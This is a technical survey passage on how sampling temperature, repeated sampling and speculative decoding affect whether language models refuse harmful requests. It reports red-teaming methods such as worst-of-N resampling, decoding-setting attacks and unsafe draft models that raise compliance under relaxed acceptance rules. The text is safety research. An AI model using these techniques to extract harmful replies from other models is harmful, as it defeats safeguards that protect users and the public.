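Reasoning models become less safe at higher temperatures. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the share of requests that got five safe replies out of five fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, varied the same settings in two models trained with PreSafe, their method for teaching a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate rose sharply above temperature 0.8, while top-p and top-k had milder effects.

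Truncation probably matters less because it only removes improbable tokens. About a third of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies in *SafeChain* were safe, so the tokens that led to harm can't all have been rare. A long chain of thought gives the sampler hundreds of chances to pick an unlikely token before the answer begins, which may be why temperature matters so much for these models.

Results for other models are mixed. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that attack success rose with temperature for most models but hardly changed for some. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. *Rethinking the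 Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that raising it from 0.1 to 1 did not necessarily weaken safeguards. The paper notes that alignment training can make a model overconfident, which reduces the effect of temperature. This fits the formula, since a refusing token with nearly all the probability keeps most of it at moderate temperatures.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), the largest study of consistency, found that higher temperatures made refusals less predictable but did not make compliance more common. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed across seeds for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, but the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at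 3.0%. Larsen suggests that sampling at high temperature may produce less coherent replies that don't really engage with the request.

Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the software and the judge. Greedy decoding should produce identical text for every seed, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of GPU rounding differences. The judge also gave mixed labels to some sets of five identical replies.

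Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, help explain how temperature can matter a great deal yet leave the average almost unchanged. They re-ran an influential 2023 experiment in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% attack success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat just from varying the decoding settings. That experiment drew eight replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, also found that raising the temperature alone increased the success rate over 25 tries per prompt.

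Chouldechova and colleagues instead drew 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under each setting separately, using two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. As temperature increased, the risk per reply fell for many prompts and rose from almost none to a little for others.

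The formula for temperature predicts this pattern. With two possible tokens, raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards one half. At temperature 2, a compliance rate of 10% on one prompt rises to 25% and a rate of 90% on another falls to 75%, so their average stays at 50%. The chance of getting at least one harmful reply in many samples depends mostly on the prompts that started near zero, because the others would have produced one anyway. If each of 100 prompts has a 1% risk of a harmful reply per sample, drawing 49 samples per prompt will produce at least one for about 39 of them. If one prompt always produces a harmful reply and the other 99 never do, the average risk per sample is still 1%, but repeated sampling produces harmful replies for only that one prompt.

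### A hidden tail or a failure to generalize?

When a model is sampled repeatedly at a fixed temperature, every reply comes from the same distribution, so $H$, the harmful-reply rate per sample, does not change. Repeated sampling therefore involves no failure to generalize to a new procedure. It finds rare harmful replies that a single sample usually misses.

Temperature is harder to classify. Without truncation, every temperature above zero gives every possible reply some probability, so raising it makes no new replies possible. But it does raise $q$ in the coverage formula $H = (1-q)a + qb$, the share of replies that pass through an uncovered partial reply. For harm to rise much, $b$, the rate of harm among those replies, must also be high. Safety training that also covered those partial replies would keep $b$ low.

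A researcher could use replies sampled at temperature 1 to estimate how much of temperature's effect on harm comes from the first token. Multiplying the ratios $p_\tau(y_t)/p_1(y_t)$ over all of a reply's tokens gives the weight the reply would have at temperature $\tau$. Using only the first token's ratio instead predicts the harm rate when the first token is sampled at $\tau$ and the rest at temperature 1. Any harm measured at $\tau$ beyond that prediction would come from later tokens. The temperature studies report harm rates rather than this comparison, so they don't test whether first-token probabilities roughly account for the change.

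Angell and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting, called importance sampling, to measure rare harm cheaply. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version $q$ of the original model $p$, draw replies from $q$, and estimate the original's harm rate on a prompt from

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is harmful}]$$

The unsafe version often produces harmful replies, and the ratio scales each one down to its probability under the original version. This method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

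Larsen's data support the other half of the prediction, that temperature matters most on borderline prompts. A prompt's labels were considered unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. This was true of 89.3% of the requests that seemed to concern copyright and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Models presumably have clearer training on self-harm than on whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm.

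The size of the tail also depends on how well refusal generalizes across prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to disguise it. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful reply was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst paraphrase, using the same sampler. A rare harmful reply to one prompt can therefore be a sign that a similar prompt would often produce one.

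### Training for the sampler

If developers know how people will sample from a model, they can train for that procedure. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call this inference-aware alignment. They consider two procedures that draw $N$ replies. Best-of-N keeps the reply that a reward model scores highest, as a careful provider might. Worst-of-N keeps the lowest-scoring reply, which represents a user who keeps asking until a reply is harmful. In the running example, a provider that drew ten replies and had a perfect reward model would show a harmful reply only if all ten were harmful, a chance of one in ten billion. A user who keeps the worst of ten has a 65% chance of getting a harmful reply.

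The model that scores best on one sample may not be the best when the score is the worst or best of several samples. Suppose model A gives replies worth 10 points 98% of the time and harmful replies worth 0 otherwise, while model B always scores 9. A is better on a single sample, averaging 9.8. But the worst of 50 replies from A is harmful 64% of the time and averages 3.6, while B still scores 9. Best-of-N has the opposite effect, raising the score of an unreliable model. A model whose replies are worth 10 half the time and are harmful the other half averages 5 on one sample but 9.99 on the best of ten.

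Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the average reward of one sample while keeping the model close to its starting point. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the same training can optimize for another procedure if it uses a suitably transformed reward. They first replace a reply's score with its rank $u$, the share of the starting model's replies that it beats. For worst-of-N, the ideal reward then rises with rank at the rate

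$$N^2 (1-u)^{N-1}\,(1-F(u))^{N-1}$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of the trained model's replies that rank at or below $u$. At the start of training $F(u) = u$. With $N = 4$ the rate is 16 for the very worst replies and 0.25 for middling ones, so a small improvement at the bottom counts 64 times as much. With $N = 1$ the rate is 1 everywhere.

For best-of-N the corresponding rate is $N^2 u^{N-1} F(u)^{N-1}$, which is zero at the bottom. Training for best-of-N therefore gives almost no reward for improving a model's worst replies, because the selection step will discard them. A provider that later served the same weights without the selection step could expose users to those replies. This follows from the formula but was not tested in the paper.

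In the harmlessness experiment, a PaLM 2 model was trained on a public set of human preferences, with a simple exponential curve in place of the ideal reward. The trained model won a comparison if its worst reply beat the starting model's worst reply. Its win rate was up to 5% higher than with the best competing method. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies, and it agreed with human preferences about harmlessness only 77% of the time. The win rate is also a relative measure, so it doesn't show how many harmful replies remained.

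*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect against repeated attempts, using a different safety training method. With 7,200 attempts per harmful prompt, the method cut the attack success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Each attempt altered the prompt at random, so the result measures robustness to new prompts and to repeated sampling together.

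Training on sampled replies tends to miss the rarest failures. For each prompt, *InfAlign* ranks replies against 100 samples from the starting model. A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear among those samples about 1% of the time, but a user who asked 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing it.

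## Speculative decoding with exact verification

Large models generate text slowly mainly because the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token. Scoring five existing tokens takes about as long as generating one, because a single read of the weights serves all five. Speculative decoding exploits this by having a small draft model write the next few tokens and the large target model check them all at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. Chen and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter draft model with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and generated text 1.9 to 2.5 times faster.

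Providers choose draft models for speed, and a draft model may refuse far less reliably than its target model. Under exact verification this difference should not matter, because the draft model affects how long a reply takes to generate but not how probable the reply is.

### The algorithm

Write $p(v)$ for the target's probability of token $v$ given the text so far, and $q(v)$ for the draft's. One round works as follows.

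1. The draft model writes $K$ tokens one at a time, sampling each from $q$.
2. The target model reads the prompt, the reply so far and all $K$ draft tokens in one pass. This gives its own distribution $p$ at each drafted position and at the position after the last one.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each draft token $v$ with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the draft, and draws a replacement from the residual distribution
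$$r(v) = \frac{\max(0,\, p(v)-q(v))}{\sum_u \max(0,\, p(u)-q(u))}$$
5. If it accepts all $K$ tokens, it draws one more from the target's distribution at the next position.

Each round therefore adds between 1 and $K+1$ tokens. The acceptance rule rejects some of the tokens that the draft proposes more often than the target would, and the residual distribution includes only tokens that the draft proposes less often. The method also works with temperature and truncation, which the software applies to the models' scores before computing $p$ and $q$.

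### Why the output follows the target

Token $v$ can end up in the reply in two ways. Either the draft proposes it and the software accepts it, or the software rejects the draft's token and draws $v$ as the replacement.

1. The draft proposes $v$ with probability $q(v)$ and the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$. The product is $\min(p(v), q(v))$.
2. The total chance of acceptance is the sum of this over all tokens, so the chance of a rejection is $R = 1 - \sum_u \min(p(u), q(u))$.
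3. For any token, $p(u) - \min(p(u), q(u)) = \max(0, p(u)-q(u))$. Summing over all tokens gives $R = \sum_u \max(0, p(u)-q(u))$, which is also the denominator of $r(v)$.
4. The chance of a rejection followed by a draw of $v$ is therefore $R \cdot r(v) = \max(0, p(v)-q(v))$.

Adding the two gives

$$\min(p(v), q(v)) + \max(0,\, p(v)-q(v)) = p(v)$$

The same argument applies at every position. Each step uses fresh random draws, so it doesn't matter whether the earlier tokens came from the draft or from a replacement. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the target model's probability for the whole reply, $P(y \mid x)$.

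Suppose the target refuses with probability 0.9 on the first token, as in the running example, and the draft has the odds reversed:

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Target, $p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft, $q$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of acceptance if proposed | 1 | 1/9 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes to comply 90% of the time, but the final reply complies only 10% of the time. If the software drew the replacement from the target's full distribution $p$ instead of the residual, which is an easy mistake, the reply would comply with probability $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

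A bad draft makes generation slower. The chance of accepting a draft token is the overlap $\sum_u \min(p(u), q(u))$, which Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, writes as one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the example it is 0.2. If the overlap were the same at every position, a round with $K = 4$ would produce $1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + 0.2^4 \approx 1.25$ tokens on average, compared with 4.1 for an overlap of 0.9. The proof covers only the text of a reply, so the draft can still affect the reply's timing. Kadadekar cites work by Wei and colleagues in which an observer used that timing to identify prompts.

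Speculative decoding also makes the target model process partial replies that it would rarely generate itself. If the draft model opens by complying, the target predicts what follows, and refusal training may have had little effect on those predictions. They affect the reply only if the software accepts the opening, and exact verification keeps that opening exactly as common as when the target runs alone. The share of replies that begin with text refusal training didn't cover therefore stays the same, and so does the rate of harm among those replies.

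Verification is simpler with greedy decoding. The draft model proposes its most probable token, and the software accepts it if it is also the target model's most probable token and otherwise replaces it with the target's. In the example, the target would refuse every time, whatever the draft proposed.

Exact verification also preserves the target model's safety failures. If the target complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 samples, it will still do so at the same rate, and faster decoding lets a user draw those samples sooner.

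### A test with an unsafe draft

A proof about the algorithm doesn't rule out errors in the software that runs it. Kadadekar tested vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, at temperature zero with three pairs of models:

| Target | Draft | Refusals, target alone | Refusals, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97% | 97% |
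| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 98% | 98% |

The refusal rates are for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The full set of 953 prompts also includes 120 adversarial prompts, 198 questions about social bias, 50 about common misconceptions, and 485 general knowledge and science questions as a control. The core experiment has 16,783 samples. The five models running alone produced 4,765 of them. The three pairs produced 5,718 under two acceptance rules, an exact one and a relaxed one that behaves almost identically at temperature zero. The other 6,300 come from a smaller set of prompts with draft lengths from 1 to 12 tokens.

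With exact verification, speculative decoding produced exactly the same text as the target model alone for 2,592 of 2,859 prompts (90.66%). Kadadekar attributes the other 267 cases to rounding. In 10 of them, the different wording also changed the label from the safety classifier, which searches for set patterns. These changes could have moved the overall safety rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, if all 10 were among the 1,404 comparisons on safety prompts and went in the same direction.

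In the most direct test, Kadadekar trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft on 12,800 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences about harmlessness, with the labels swapped so that the worse reply counted as better. On its own, the altered draft refused 2% of AdvBench requests, down from 93%. When the unchanged 3-billion-parameter target checked its tokens, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft. Using a draft compressed to 4-bit weights also left the outputs unchanged.

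This comparison is between runs with two different draft models, so it doesn't show that the output matched the target running alone. The perfect match is still evidence against a fault that let draft tokens through wrongly, since that would almost certainly have changed some of the text. The two runs probably matched each other more often than they matched the target alone because the target scored blocks of the same size in both, which kept most of the rounding the same.

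All of this is expected from the algorithm. Kadadekar presents the altered-draft result as a check on the software rather than a discovery, and found no other public comparison of safety with and without ordinary speculative decoding.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether two rates differ. With a small sample it will usually find no significant difference, even if a real one exists, so a null result is weak evidence that the rates are equal. An equivalence test instead assumes that the rates differ by at least a chosen margin, here 3 percentage points, until the data show otherwise. The researcher tests the hypothesis that speculative decoding raises the rate by at least 3 points and the hypothesis that it lowers the rate by at least 3 points, and treats the rates as equivalent only if the data reject both. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking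 that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points.

Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons in the core experiment passed. The other two were on the knowledge and science questions, where both versions got the maximum score, so the estimated standard error was zero and the formula did not work.

These passes are weaker evidence than they appear. For two independent samples of 100 replies each, with a refusal rate of 79%, the 90% interval extends about 9.5 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the true rates were identical, each version would need about 3,200 replies to have an 80% chance of passing at a 3-point margin. Kadadekar estimates that the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was between 7.4 and 8.3 points for each pair of models, or about 4.3 points after pooling. One comparison in a later run reportedly passed with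 an observed change of 2.7 points. To stay within the 3-point margin, its interval would have had to extend less than 0.3 points on the upper side, which is too narrow for a few hundred replies.

Comparing the texts directly avoids most of this problem, because two identical replies have no sampling noise between them. The 10 changed labels and 4,006 unchanged outputs are therefore better evidence than the 25 passes.

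The study also used an effect-size measure, Cohen's $h$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

Kadadekar required $|h|$ to stay below 0.1, but chose this threshold after finding that the largest value for AdvBench refusals was 0.024. Kadadekar acknowledges that this is circular and recommends a conventional threshold of 0.2 for future users. On the other safety prompts, $|h|$ reached 0.054.

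The largest target in these matched comparisons had 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter draft and found that it refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests over 700 replies. But Kadadekar did not run the 70-billion-parameter model alone, so that rate has no baseline.

The restriction to temperature zero matters more, because the software then only has to check whether two tokens match. The experiment therefore barely tests the random acceptance rule or the residual distribution, and a mistake like the one that gives 0.18 instead of 0.1 would not show up. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, checked both at temperature 0.6, with a 7-billion-parameter target solving mathematics problems. The observed acceptance rate matched the average of $\min(1, p/q)$ to within 0.0004, and a separate test on artificial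 distributions confirmed that the output followed the target. This is good evidence that Meng's implementation is correct, but other serving programs need their own tests.

Safety is also harder to compare at higher temperatures. Chen and colleagues note that speculative and ordinary sampling use random numbers differently, so the same seed gives different text even when both are correct. Researchers then have to compare compliance rates, and detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with 80% power takes about 3,800 independent replies from each version. Comparing the software's output probabilities with the target model's, as Meng did, takes far fewer replies.

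### Rounding

Chen and colleagues say their guarantee holds "within hardware numerics". Computers store a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives two examples. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the second example, eight numbers that should add up to zero give 102 different totals depending on their order.

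A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each layer. The order of addition, and therefore the result, can change with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that the server processes together. When a batch is too small to give every processor core its own sum, the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts. Repeating the calculation on the same batch gives the same result, but users can't control how many other people are using the server, so a user who sends the same prompt twice at temperature zero may get two different replies.

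Thinking Machines had a model answer one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 another. All 1,000 replies were identical when the model used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS describes the same problem in SGLang, another serving program, and adopts the same kind of routine.

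In speculative decoding, the target model scores several tokens at once, which changes the order of addition and can therefore change rounding. The effect seems to be no larger than that of batch size. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, sent 500 chat requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature zero. Without speculative decoding, the average reply length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens across batch sizes. With three kinds of speculative decoding, it ranged from 675 to 750, and the replies were not consistently longer or shorter. Liu and colleagues conclude that rounding explains the differences better than a bug, though this check would miss a bug that didn't change the average length.

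Kadadekar also tested the effect of numerical precision by re-running the three pairs in bf16, a 16-bit format that has a wider range than fp16 but keeps fewer significant digits. According to the abstract, this changed 36% to 53% of the output, but the results section gives those figures as the share of replies that stayed identical (39.92%, 36.15% and 52.70%), which means that between 47% and 64% of replies changed. The AdvBench refusal rate fell by one point for the Llama pair and stayed the same for the other two. The largest change on any safety measure was the 2.7-point change on adversarial prompts.

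Rounding flips a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, which is why it can change so much text but so few refusals. Meng gives the example of two distributions, one with probabilities $\frac{1}{2}+\delta$ and $\frac{1}{2}-\delta$ and the other with these swapped. When $\delta$ is tiny, the distributions are almost identical, but their top choices always differ. In the running example, the refusing token's score is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the complying token's, a gap far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse. If the probabilities were 0.501 and 0.499, the gap would be only 0.004.

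When the software always takes the top token, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. A long reply contains many near ties between harmless alternatives such as synonyms. Rounding can turn a refusal into compliance only if there is a near tie at one of the few tokens that decide between them, which should happen mainly on borderline prompts. When the software samples instead, near ties have no special importance, because rounding changes a probability such as 0.1 only slightly, and the refusal rate changes just as little.

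### Training and serving software

Rounding also causes trouble during training. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the model's practice replies with fast serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the updates with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they use different routines and so assign different probabilities to the same tokens. *QaRL* (2026) expresses the mismatch as a ratio,

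$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{serve}}(v)}$$

which should be 1 for every token. When it isn't, the model trains on samples from a slightly different distribution than the one it is updating.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a greedy answer to a mathematics problem in which Qwen3-8B's most likely next token depended on the software running it. After "The problem states", the serving software produced "that", but the training software gave the highest probability, about 0.56, to a colon and a line break. Most tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both programs. In a smaller Qwen3 model, the average difference was also small, but in each batch of training data the probabilities of a few tokens differed by a factor of up to about 2.7 (a difference of 1 in log probability).

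To measure what this does to training, the same paper introduces VeXact, a serving program whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. The paper reports two runs that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a simple form of reinforcement learning, one using VeXact and the other vLLM. With vLLM, performance improved at first but declined after step 280, and the score on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, performance kept improving and the score reached 0.534.

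A more common training method, GRPO, makes several updates from each batch of replies. It compares each token's current probability with its probability before the updates, and developers can take the old value from either the training software or the serving software. With the training software's value, the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered and later collapsed to almost zero. With the serving software's value, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed at about 0.93. Runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model gave the same overall result.

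Small numerical differences can do this much damage because training applies them repeatedly. When updates used the training software's value, the errors systematically pushed them in different directions for rewarded and penalised tokens. When updates used the serving software's value, they changed the probabilities that the training software computes, which did not always improve the serving software's output. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none under VeXact.

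### Correcting the mismatch

Importance sampling, the reweighting that Angell and colleagues used to estimate rare harm, offers an exact correction for the next-token probabilities: multiply each token's update by $w$. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can fail. Let $p$ now be the training software's probability for a token, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the two programs' log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

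$$w = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

A disagreement of a given size therefore affects unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.06 for one with probability 0.9. In one model that Yu and colleagues trained, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 7.07 and its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens could dominate an update.

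The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert is either selected or not, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones process a token. Yu and colleagues found that these differences in expert selection account for much of the extreme variation.

The proposed fixes either limit the damage from the mismatch or remove its source. Truncated importance sampling caps $w$ at a fixed value. Other methods ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, or reject whole replies whose total mismatch is too large. In the VeXact experiments, capping individual tokens and rejecting whole replies together came closest to training without a mismatch.

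Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the token's probability:

$$\min\big(w,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.1 for one with probability 0.9. This treats disagreements of the same size in the same way, whereas a fixed cap of 1.5 would cut the ratio of 1.58 on the unlikely token and leave the ratio on the likely one unchanged. Of the corrections tested, the method had the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

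That difference between caps could matter for refusal. A model that has learned to refuse gives low probability to tokens that begin a compliant answer, so a fixed cap would sometimes make the penalty for those tokens too small. This follows from the formula, but Yu and colleagues measured only mathematical ability.

Developers can reduce the mismatch itself by using fp16 instead of bf16, or by making the training software reuse the experts that the serving software chose. When a system generates practice replies with low-precision weights, QaRL makes the training calculation follow the same low-precision arithmetic. VeXact goes further and uses the same routines in training and serving, with a fixed order of addition. The fixed order is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest way to split up each calculation.

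The VeXact experiments, like Yu and colleagues', concentrate on mathematics, so they don't show how the mismatch affects refusal. During safety training, it could make the model learn to refuse less reliably. A developer who then tests the model on the serving software would see this, because the test uses the same probabilities that users will get. The risk is greater if the developer measures refusal with the training software and assumes the rate will be the same on the serving software. A log-probability difference of 1 at the first token would change a compliance rate of 0.1 to 0.27 or 0.04, depending on its direction, though differences that large are rare.

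Kadadekar's switch from fp16 to bf16 is the closest available evidence on whether refusal carries over between two numerical versions of the same model, and it produced small changes. But the comparison included no mixture-of-experts models, which are the most prone to large disagreements. For those models, a developer could compare the two programs' probabilities for the first few tokens of replies to harmful prompts. This would reveal a shift too small to show up in a few hundred sampled replies.

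## Speculative decoding with relaxed acceptance

Exact verification often discards acceptable tokens. If the draft model writes "large" where the target model gives "big" a slightly higher probability, the software may discard that word and everything drafted after it. Relaxed acceptance rules keep more of the draft, so each pass through the target model yields more text, but the reply no longer follows the target model's distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that the main serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, support relaxed acceptance.

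### What each rule produces

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distributions of the common relaxed acceptance rules. The target model gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$, and the draft model gives it $q(v)$. In the running example, the target complies with probability 0.1 and the draft with probability 0.9.

Interpolation checks the draft against a blend of the two models. With weight $\lambda$ on the target, the software accepts token $v$ with probability

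$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda p(v) + (1-\lambda)\, q(v)}{q(v)}\right)$$

and the output distribution is the blend itself, $\lambda p(v) + (1-\lambda) q(v)$. With equal weights, the reply complies half the time. Some methods fix $\lambda$ in advance and others predict it from the context. One variant, fuzzy speculative decoding, only ever uses the extremes. It accepts whatever the draft proposes when the two distributions are close, and otherwise samples from the target.

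Lenience keeps the exact rule but multiplies the target's probability by a constant. For a factor $\ell$ between 0 and 1, the software accepts $v$ with probability $\min(1, p(v)/(\ell q(v)))$ and draws replacements from the same residual distribution as exact verification. The output is

$$P(v) = \begin{cases} \Delta\, p(v) + (1-\Delta)\, q(v) & \text{if } q(v) \le p(v) \\ q(v) & \text{if } p(v) < q(v) \le p(v)/\ell \\ p(v)/\ell & \text{if } q(v) > p(v)/\ell \end{cases}$$

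where $\Delta$ is the rejection rate under lenience divided by the rejection rate under exact verification. No token can become more than $1/\ell$ times as probable as the target would make it. With $\ell = 0.5$, the chance of complying rises from 0.1 to 0.2, however strongly the draft favours it. The cap applies to each token separately, though. If a harmful reply depended on four unlikely tokens in a row, it could become up to 16 times as probable.

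A learned judge is a small classifier that can overrule the rejection of a draft token. When the draft overrates a token, the token's output probability is $q(v)$ if the judge approves it and $p(v)$ if not. The example reply therefore complies with probability 0.9 with approval and 0.1 without it. AutoJudge, one such method, creates its training labels by putting the draft's token into the target's answer and checking whether the final answer stays the same. This requires tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the judge is not trained to distinguish a refusal from a complying opening.

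The last family accepts every draft token in an allowed set $A$, which a truncation rule picks from the target's probabilities. SpecCascade uses min-p for this, and the "typical acceptance" rule of Medusa, a system that drafts with extra prediction heads on the target model, uses a threshold that depends on how uncertain the target is. The output is the draft's distribution, cut down to the allowed set:

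$$P(v) = \frac{q(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} q(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A$$

With a min-p base of 0.1, the threshold in the example is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The complying token clears it, so the software accepts everything the draft proposes and the reply complies with probability 0.9. With a base of 0.2, the threshold is 0.18, so the complying token is excluded and the reply never complies. Because the target determines only which tokens are allowed and their frequencies come from the draft, the probability of compliance drops from 0.9 to 0 as the base passes 1/9. Ordinary min-p sampling from the target would give compliance probabilities of 0.1 and 0 at bases of 0.1 and 0.2.

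| Rule | Chance of accepting the draft's first token | Chance that the reply complies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Interpolation, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lenience, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge that approves the complying token | 1 | 0.9 |
| Judge that does not | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Allowed set, min-p base 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Allowed set, min-p base 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

When the draft model is this unsafe, almost all the extra speed comes from accepting complying openings. An allowed set, like temperature, acts on individual tokens. If ten complying tokens shared the 0.1 probability equally, each would have a probability of 0.01, and a base of 0.1 would exclude them all.

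### Accuracy and overshoot

Earlier evaluations of allowed-set rules often compared a truncated system with an untruncated target, which credited the acceptance rule with the benefits of truncation. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* instead compares each rule with exact verification of a target that uses the same truncation. In this comparison, SpecCascade loses 0.38 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 6.67 points on AIME, a much harder competition. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.67-point loss could come from as few as two problems. With a 72-billion-parameter target and a 0.5-billion-parameter draft, SpecCascade averaged about 0.9 points below its baseline on MATH, which is of intermediate difficulty.

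The same paper traces most of the damage to overshoot, where the draft model gives a token far more probability than the target model does. On a programming test, a version of interpolation that capped overshooting tokens solved 75% to 76% of problems at every weight tested, about the same as exact verification. A version that blended those tokens instead of capping them solved 50% to 66%. But the cap also removed most of the speedup. The system accepted about 5.6 tokens per check, compared with 5.5 under exact verification and 6 to 9 without the cap.

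A ceiling on overshoot should also protect refusal, for example when a complying token has probability 0.9 under the draft model and 0.1 under the target. However, the paper's benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, multilingual knowledge and tool use, not safety. Accuracy on them may be a poor proxy for safety, since a solution can stay correct through many changes of wording, while a refusal may depend on one or two tokens.

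### Does refusal follow the draft?

If a looser acceptance check moves refusal behaviour towards the draft model's, as predicted, the reliability of refusals should depend on the draft's own safety training. A draft that refuses as reliably as the target should do little damage, but developers rarely train drafts to refuse. Most methods train the draft to imitate the target's next-token probabilities (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*). Whether the draft also learns the target's refusals presumably depends on how many harmful requests its training text contains.

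Zhang and colleagues ran the first systematic safety test of relaxed rules. They applied six of them to 200 harmful and adversarial prompts from four standard datasets, at temperature zero, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. They swept each rule's settings from strict to loose and scored the result by how much of the gap between draft and target it preserved:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}}$$

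where $x$ is the share of prompts that fail to produce a harmful reply. A score of 1 matches the target and 0 matches the draft. Converted back into attack success rates, the averages are:

| | Qwen3, 8B target and 0.6B draft | Llama 3, 8B target and 1B draft |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 10.5% | 8.5% |
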